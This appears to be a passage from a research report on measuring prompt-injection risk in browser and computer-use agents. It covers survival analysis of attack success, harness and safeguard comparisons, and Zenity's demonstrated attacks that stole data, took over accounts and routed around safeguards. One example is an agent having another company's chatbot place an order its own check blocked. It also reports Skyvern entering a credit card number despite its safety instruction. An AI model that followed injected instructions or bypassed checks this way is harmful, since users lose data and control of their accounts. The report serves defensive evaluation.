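The method requires the scoring program to check for the harmful act after every step, or to record when it happened. It also assumes that the agent behaves as it would under the shorter limit. This may not hold if the agent is told how many steps remain. In some of Nikolić and colleagues' utility tests, for example, the harness sent a warning at step 110 that the agent had ten steps left and could declare the task unsolvable. A warning like this might make an agent hurry or give up.

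Such a curve also can't show the effect of an untested limit. Liao and colleagues' two modes don't isolate the effect of the limit, because they also differ in starting point. A direct test would run the same attacks from the same page with limits of, say, 10, 25, 50 and 100 steps, without telling the agent the limit.

### Treating stopped runs as unfinished

When the harness stops a run at step 10 before the attack has succeeded, statisticians call the observation censored, because the attack might have succeeded later. Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, since they know only that those patients survived at least that long. They use survival analysis, a branch of statistics for measuring how long it takes until something happens.

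Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, apply survival analysis to a related problem. They simulate a malicious user who tries up to ten strategies to get an agent to help with a harmful task, and they record which strategy succeeds first. Their measure of time is therefore the number of strategies, but the same tools would work with the agent's steps:

- A discovery curve, D(t), gives the share of cases in which an attack has succeeded by time t.
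- The restricted mean adds up the values of D(t) to the end of the test, so early successes count for more than late ones.
- The hazard is the chance that an attack succeeds at the next point in time if it has not succeeded before.

Suppose that attacks on each of two agents succeed in half of all runs with a 50-step limit, always at step 15 for the first agent and at step 40 for the second. Both agents have an attack success rate of 50%, but the restricted mean is 0.5 × 36 = 18 for the first and 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 for the second. The difference matters because a user has less time to step in when attacks succeed early.

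Talokar and colleagues also compare hazards between languages separately for each harmful goal, so that a few easy goals can't distort the comparison. Researchers could compare agents or harnesses the same way, as long as all of them faced the same attacks.

An agent can finish the user's task and stop without following the injection. That run is complete, because the attack can no longer succeed. Counting it as censored would wrongly imply that the agent might still follow the injection later.

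An invented example shows how much this matters. Out of 100 runs, the attack succeeds at step 10 in 10. In another 30, the agent finishes the user's task at step 10 without following the injection, and in 20 a fault in the test machine stops the run at the same point. The remaining 40 runs end at step 30, half with a successful attack and half with only the user's task done. The attack success rate by step 30 depends on how the researchers count the runs:

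| Treatment of the runs | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped runs count as failed attacks | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Stopped runs are left out | 30 / 80 | 37.5% |
| Stopped runs count as unfinished | 10% + 60% × 50% | 40% |
| Stopped and completed runs both count as unfinished | 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 | 55% |

The third method is correct here. Without the fault, 60% of runs would have continued after step 10, and half of the runs that did continue ended in a successful attack. The last method is the standard Kaplan–Meier estimate. It suits Talokar and colleagues' test because the simulated user gives up only after the last permitted strategy, but it overestimates the risk when agents can finish their work and stop.

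The calculation assumes that the stopped runs would have continued like the others. This is reasonable if a random machine fault stopped the run, but not if the agent was stopped while repeating the same actions. The calculation also can't estimate what happens beyond the last step of the longest run. If every run has the same ten-step limit and nothing else stops a run early, the estimate at step 10 equals the ordinary attack success rate. Only longer runs can show how many more attacks would have succeeded.

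## Harnesses and safeguards: the tested agent and the shipped product

A test harness may impose a step limit that the product doesn't have. But a product usually adds safeguards that a benchmark leaves out, such as a detector for malicious comments or a request for the user's approval before the agent deletes a folder. It also gives the agent access to real accounts and files, which a sandbox lacks. An attack success rate measured on the model alone can therefore be higher or lower than the product's.

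### What a product adds and what it exposes

Besides detectors and confirmation requests, a product may have action checks, which block the model's next step if it looks dangerous. It may also have hard limits, which keep the agent away from certain sites or files regardless of the model's output.

Not every product has all four. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of released agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, while Perplexity's Comet browser continues on its own after the user starts it. The index found no safety tests of Comet as an agent by Perplexity or outsiders.

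An agent built into a browser can also use whatever the user is logged in to. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) gives bank accounts, healthcare portals and social media as examples. This access removes some of the obstacles that stop attacks in tests, such as the login pages in Saban's VPI-Bench runs.

### One model in six harnesses

In the largest comparison of harnesses, Wu and colleagues ran 505 attacks on every combination of six open-source harnesses and seven models. The overall attack success rate was 32.55% across injected instructions, deceptive pages and harmful requests from users, and 33.54% for injected instructions alone.

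The first two columns of the table below are averages over all seven models. The last two show how often the agent, using one particular model, resisted an attack of any of the three types. All figures exclude capability failures.

| Harness | ASR, injections | ASR, all attacks | Resisted, with GPT-4o | Resisted, with Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 49.44% | 42.31% | 57.45% | 68.95% |
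| Browser Use, text | 35.38% | 33.84% | 60.90% | 73.17% |
| Browser Use, screenshots | 40.55% | 34.08% | 64.46% | 74.89% |
| Agent-E | 25.16% | 20.24% | 83.79% | 75.19% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 8.04% | 21.80% | 61.94% | 91.55% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 39.79% | 41.99% | 42.89% | 77.59% |

GPT-4o resisted 83.79% of attacks in the Agent-E harness but only 42.89% in Skyvern 2.0. The best harness also depends on the model. With Opus 4.5 in place of GPT-4o, Skyvern 2.0 moves from last place to second and Agent-E drops from first to third. In Wu and colleagues' statistical analysis, the harness, the model and the interaction between them all had significant effects (p < 10⁻⁴⁵). Chance variation between runs is too small to explain such gaps, since the standard deviation averaged 1.73 percentage points when Wu and colleagues repeated the full benchmark three times with two of the models.

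A new version of a harness can change the result as much as a new model can. Injections succeeded five times as often against Skyvern 2.0 as against Skyvern 1.0.

Across the six harnesses, injections succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.5 (36.03%) and GPT-4o (35.86%). Opus 4.5 had the better overall record because it did better against deceptive pages and carried out only 3.25% of harmful user requests. How often a model refuses harmful user requests is therefore a poor guide to how it handles injections.

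### Which parts of a harness help

Wu and colleagues then changed one part of a harness at a time, using GPT-4o and a sample of 100 attacks placed in web pages. They measured the share of attacks reaching a given stage that were stopped there.

| Change to the harness | Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E passes on every page element instead of a filtered selection | Perception | 56.94% | 50.70% |
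| Skyvern 1.0 loses the instruction that ties its plan to the user's goal | Planning | 70.73% | 54.05% |
| Agent-E's planner also receives the user's original request | Planning | 19.35% | 43.59% |

The first difference could easily be chance in a sample this small. The other two are larger, and in both cases the agent resisted more attacks when its planner was given the user's goal. Agent-E divides the work among several model roles. One role may summarise a page that contains an injected step, and the next may treat that step as part of its instructions. A planner that also has the user's request can detect that the step doesn't match it.

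Few attacks failed at the last stage, when the harness turns a plan into clicks and keystrokes. Harnesses that use a language model for this stage stopped less than 5% of the web attacks that reached it, and harnesses that use fixed rules stopped none. By then the attack consists of ordinary actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a visible field. But none of these harnesses had a dedicated safety check at that stage, so the result doesn't show how well such a check would work.

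Safety instructions can also lose their effect during a run. Skyvern 1.0, for example, had to complete a job application form that asked for a credit card number at the end. It at first refused to enter the number, correctly noting that it should not give out sensitive information. But it did not detect that the form had gone through and kept trying. After several rounds it decided that the field was necessary and entered the number, although the safety instruction was still in its prompt.

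### Two commercial systems

Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial systems with their default models:

| System | Model | ASR, all attacks | ASR, injections | ASR, deceptive pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.85% | 16.67% | 22.12% |
| Gemini Computer Use | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15.14% | 14.29% | 25.51% |

Both overall rates are lower than any open-source harness's. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of stronger safeguards, but neither model ran in the open-source harnesses, so the models themselves could explain the difference. Skyvern 1.0 had a lower rate than either system for injections alone. Haiku and Flash are their makers' smaller, cheaper models, so the results don't cover the companies' strongest agents.

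In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its own attacker succeeded in 12.0% of attempts against Haiku 4.5 alone and in 2.4% with the latest safeguards of its Chrome extension. Wu and colleagues' figure for injections is about seven times the 2.4% rate, but the two tests used different attacks and harnesses, and Wu and colleagues also counted their pages without attack text.

### Whether the user approves

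Operator's security can depend heavily on the user. On RedTeamCUA, the attack success rate against Operator was 7.57% with its checks and 30.89% when every request was approved.

For the lower figure, Liao and colleagues counted an attack as blocked whenever Operator's injection detector raised an alarm or Operator asked for confirmation while carrying out the attacker's goal. Operator needs the user's permission to continue in either case, and they assumed that an attentive user would refuse. The higher figure assumes that the user approves everything.

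The detector seems to have provided most of the protection. The checks cut the attempt rate from 47.84% to 14.06%, almost as steep a fall as in the attack success rate, so they mostly stopped runs before the agent began to pursue the attacker's goal. Of the 50 runs that started from the beginning of the task, the detector ended 30 and a confirmation request ended only 3. However, such a detector protects users only if they heed its warning.

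Most users probably fall somewhere between these extremes. For a single run rather than the best of three, the average success rates were 2.9% with the checks and 17.8% without them. If a user approves everything in a share q of runs and refuses in the others, the expected rate is

ASR(q) = (1 − q) × 2.9% + q × 17.8%

The rate would be about 10% for a user who approves half of requests and about 16% for one who approves 90%. The formula uses the same approval rate for malicious and harmless requests, which may be too pessimistic if the danger is obvious from the request.

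There appears to be no published figure for how often people approve requests from browser agents. The closest work, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2026), describes a user study of what influences people's permission decisions and a model built to predict those decisions. It also argues that conventional permission systems do not suit agents. Until someone measures approval rates in ordinary use, neither of Operator's two figures can be treated as typical.

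### Anthropic's tests with safeguards on

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with and without the company's strongest protection, which it calls auto mode. In auto mode, probes inspect what a page or tool returns before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier blocks actions that look dangerous.

The browser test has 129 scenarios, and the attacker gets ten tries at each. Anthropic chose the scenarios so that the agent always sees the attack, which removes the first two obstacles an attacker would face in real use. The agent runs in the harness of Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's products. These are the results with extended thinking switched on:

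| Model | Successful tries, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The models differ widely without safeguards but hardly at all in auto mode. For Opus 4.8, the safeguards reduced about 400 successful tries to one. Claude Cowork users never get the unprotected version, because Anthropic always runs the product with at least the probes. The first two columns therefore describe the models, not the risk of using the product.

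Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.8%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies to scenarios like the ones Anthropic chose. The injection results also don't include a utility figure, so they don't show how often auto mode would block harmless work. In Rong and colleagues' tests of Claude Sonnet 5.5, an outside check stopped obvious attacks but also kept the agent from finishing its users' tasks.

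The probes achieved much less by themselves in Anthropic's test of agents that operate a desktop. An automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 14 scenarios:

| Model | Successful tries, no safeguards | Successful tries, with probes | Scenarios with a success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 and 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 and 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 and 4 |
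| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 0.46% | 4 and 3 |

The probes stopped between about a quarter and half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the number of vulnerable scenarios barely changed, so the probes did little against an attacker who keeps trying. Safeguards for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had the same weakness. VentureBeat reports that in a test on a graphical interface, they lowered the attack success rate after 200 tries only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

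The near-perfect browser results may therefore be due in large part to the second layer, the classifier that checks actions. The two tests differ in too many ways to prove this, and Anthropic did not publish browser results for each layer separately. Anthropic designed the layers to fail independently. If the probes miss 60% of attacks and the classifier misses 2%, independent layers would together miss 1.2%. If every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the probes, the two layers would together miss 2%, the same as the classifier alone.

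Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the Chrome extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. A result for a product therefore needs a date or version number as well as the model's name.

The model names of newer products can be misleading. The injection tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 include a fallback that users will also encounter, in which the older Opus 4.8 answers requests that certain classifiers block. Opus 4.8 was much easier to attack than Opus 5 in the browser test without safeguards, so it matters which model is running when the agent encounters an injection. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity.

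### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

Outside researchers usually can't run hundreds of controlled tests on a commercial product, but they can try to break its security. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington examined seven AI browsers and browser assistants. They used the stable versions current in late January and early February 2026, on a Mac, with their own accounts and no real users' data.

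The same-origin policy is a browser security rule that prevents one website from reading or changing another site's content. If a malicious site and a bank are open in the same browser, the malicious site cannot read the account balance. But an agent that can read both pages could copy the balance to the malicious site. The protection then depends on whether the agent resists instructions injected by that site.

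| Product | Result |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, in Agent Mode | Complete attack, with data taken from another site |
| Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity Comet | The agent had the access that the attack requires, but the researchers did not show a complete attack |
| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | More limited agent features and stronger security |

The middle row means that if an injection worked on one of those three products, the browser's usual barrier between sites would not contain the damage. It does not show that injections work on them. Even the attack on Atlas works only if the site that holds the data allows other pages to embed it, and many sensitive sites don't.

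Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every company more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent substantive replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete injection attack. The researchers advised particular caution with Claude for Chrome, which can run code inside web pages. The results describe the versions of early 2026, and the companies have since changed their products.

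### Zenity's demonstrations

The security company Zenity showed complete attacks on five products. The attacks began with ordinary content such as an email, a calendar invitation or a link in a social media post. Zenity published its first findings on Perplexity's Comet browser in March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026), Perplexity had fixed the underlying fault by then. Zenity presented its full findings at the Black Hat security conference in August.

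The outcomes in the next table come mostly from *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, Zenity's own account. The responses also draw on two news reports, SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* and NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts*.

| Product | What Zenity demonstrated | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | Theft of local files, takeover of a password manager account, control of the computer | Blocked access to local files, but Zenity got past the block twice |
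| Claude in Chrome | Theft of emails, sharing of a whole Google Drive, takeover of Slack, X and Claude accounts | Zenity reported the attack to Anthropic, but neither account describes a specific fix |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp, an Amazon order, access to private code | Updated the protections earlier in 2026, scheduled Atlas's retirement for 9 August and extended the protections to the new ChatGPT app |
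| Chrome with Gemini | Deletion of live cloud servers, control of the computer | Fixed every reported flaw |
| Edge with Copilot | Leak of the browsing history, corruption of a database | Did not fix every reported flaw |

SC Media reports that Google was the only one of the five companies to fix all the flaws. The others told Zenity that they could not reproduce some flaws, did not consider them worth fixing or already knew about them.

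Several of the attacks got around safeguards that a security test might count as protection. The attack on Claude worked in the mode that asks the user before acting. Either the mode did not ask about the harmful steps or the user approved them, and each would need a different fix. On Amazon, OpenAI's safeguards prevented Atlas from completing a purchase. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, Atlas then asked Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order, and it did. A check for clicks on the payment button might not stop a message to another company's chatbot. Wu and colleagues' agents had the same problem on a smaller scale, because each step looked harmless by itself.

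Hard limits held up better in some cases, but a limit has to cover every route an attacker could use. Perplexity blocked the route Zenity had reported, but Zenity found others. Michael Bargury, Zenity's technology chief, still prefers limits written into the code to instructions telling a model what not to do.

Zenity sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but the companies' fixes show that at least some of the flaws were real. The age of the findings is a bigger problem for anyone choosing a browser today, because Zenity reported its Atlas findings in January and OpenAI updated the browser before the August presentation. Zenity's account also gives no version numbers, so readers can't match each attack to specific safeguards.

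### Possible attacks and likely attacks

A demonstration proves that an attack can work on the version tested, with the accounts and settings the researchers used. It does not provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts failed first. Zenity may have succeeded on the first try or after hundreds. An attack with a 0.2% chance of success per try has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent tries. If the team showed that success on stage, it would look the same as an attack that works every time.

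Demonstrations therefore can't be used to rank products. News reports on Zenity's work disagree about which product did best. SC Media names Chrome with Gemini, which it says kept the researchers from reaching local files, while Gulf News reports that Atlas had the most robust protections. Zenity's own account describes an attack through Gemini that gained control of the computer. Without the number of attempts on each product, these accounts can't show which is safest.

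A low measured rate does not rule out a successful demonstration. The test may not include the attacker's route. Zenity planted false entries in the user's browsing history, and a benchmark that places all its attacks in web pages would miss that weakness no matter how many times it was run. Even a random selection of scenarios can miss a rare one. If one scenario in 1,000 is vulnerable, a test of 129 random scenarios has an 88% chance of including no vulnerable ones (0.999^129). An attacker can search for that one scenario and then use it on every user who matches it.

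Anthropic's result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome. The attack may have worked on an older model or older safeguards, or along a route that the scenarios do not cover. To find out, researchers could turn each demonstrated attack into a test case, run it many times on the current product with test accounts and the default safeguards on, and report the number of tries and successes. No one appears to have published such a test of Zenity's attacks.
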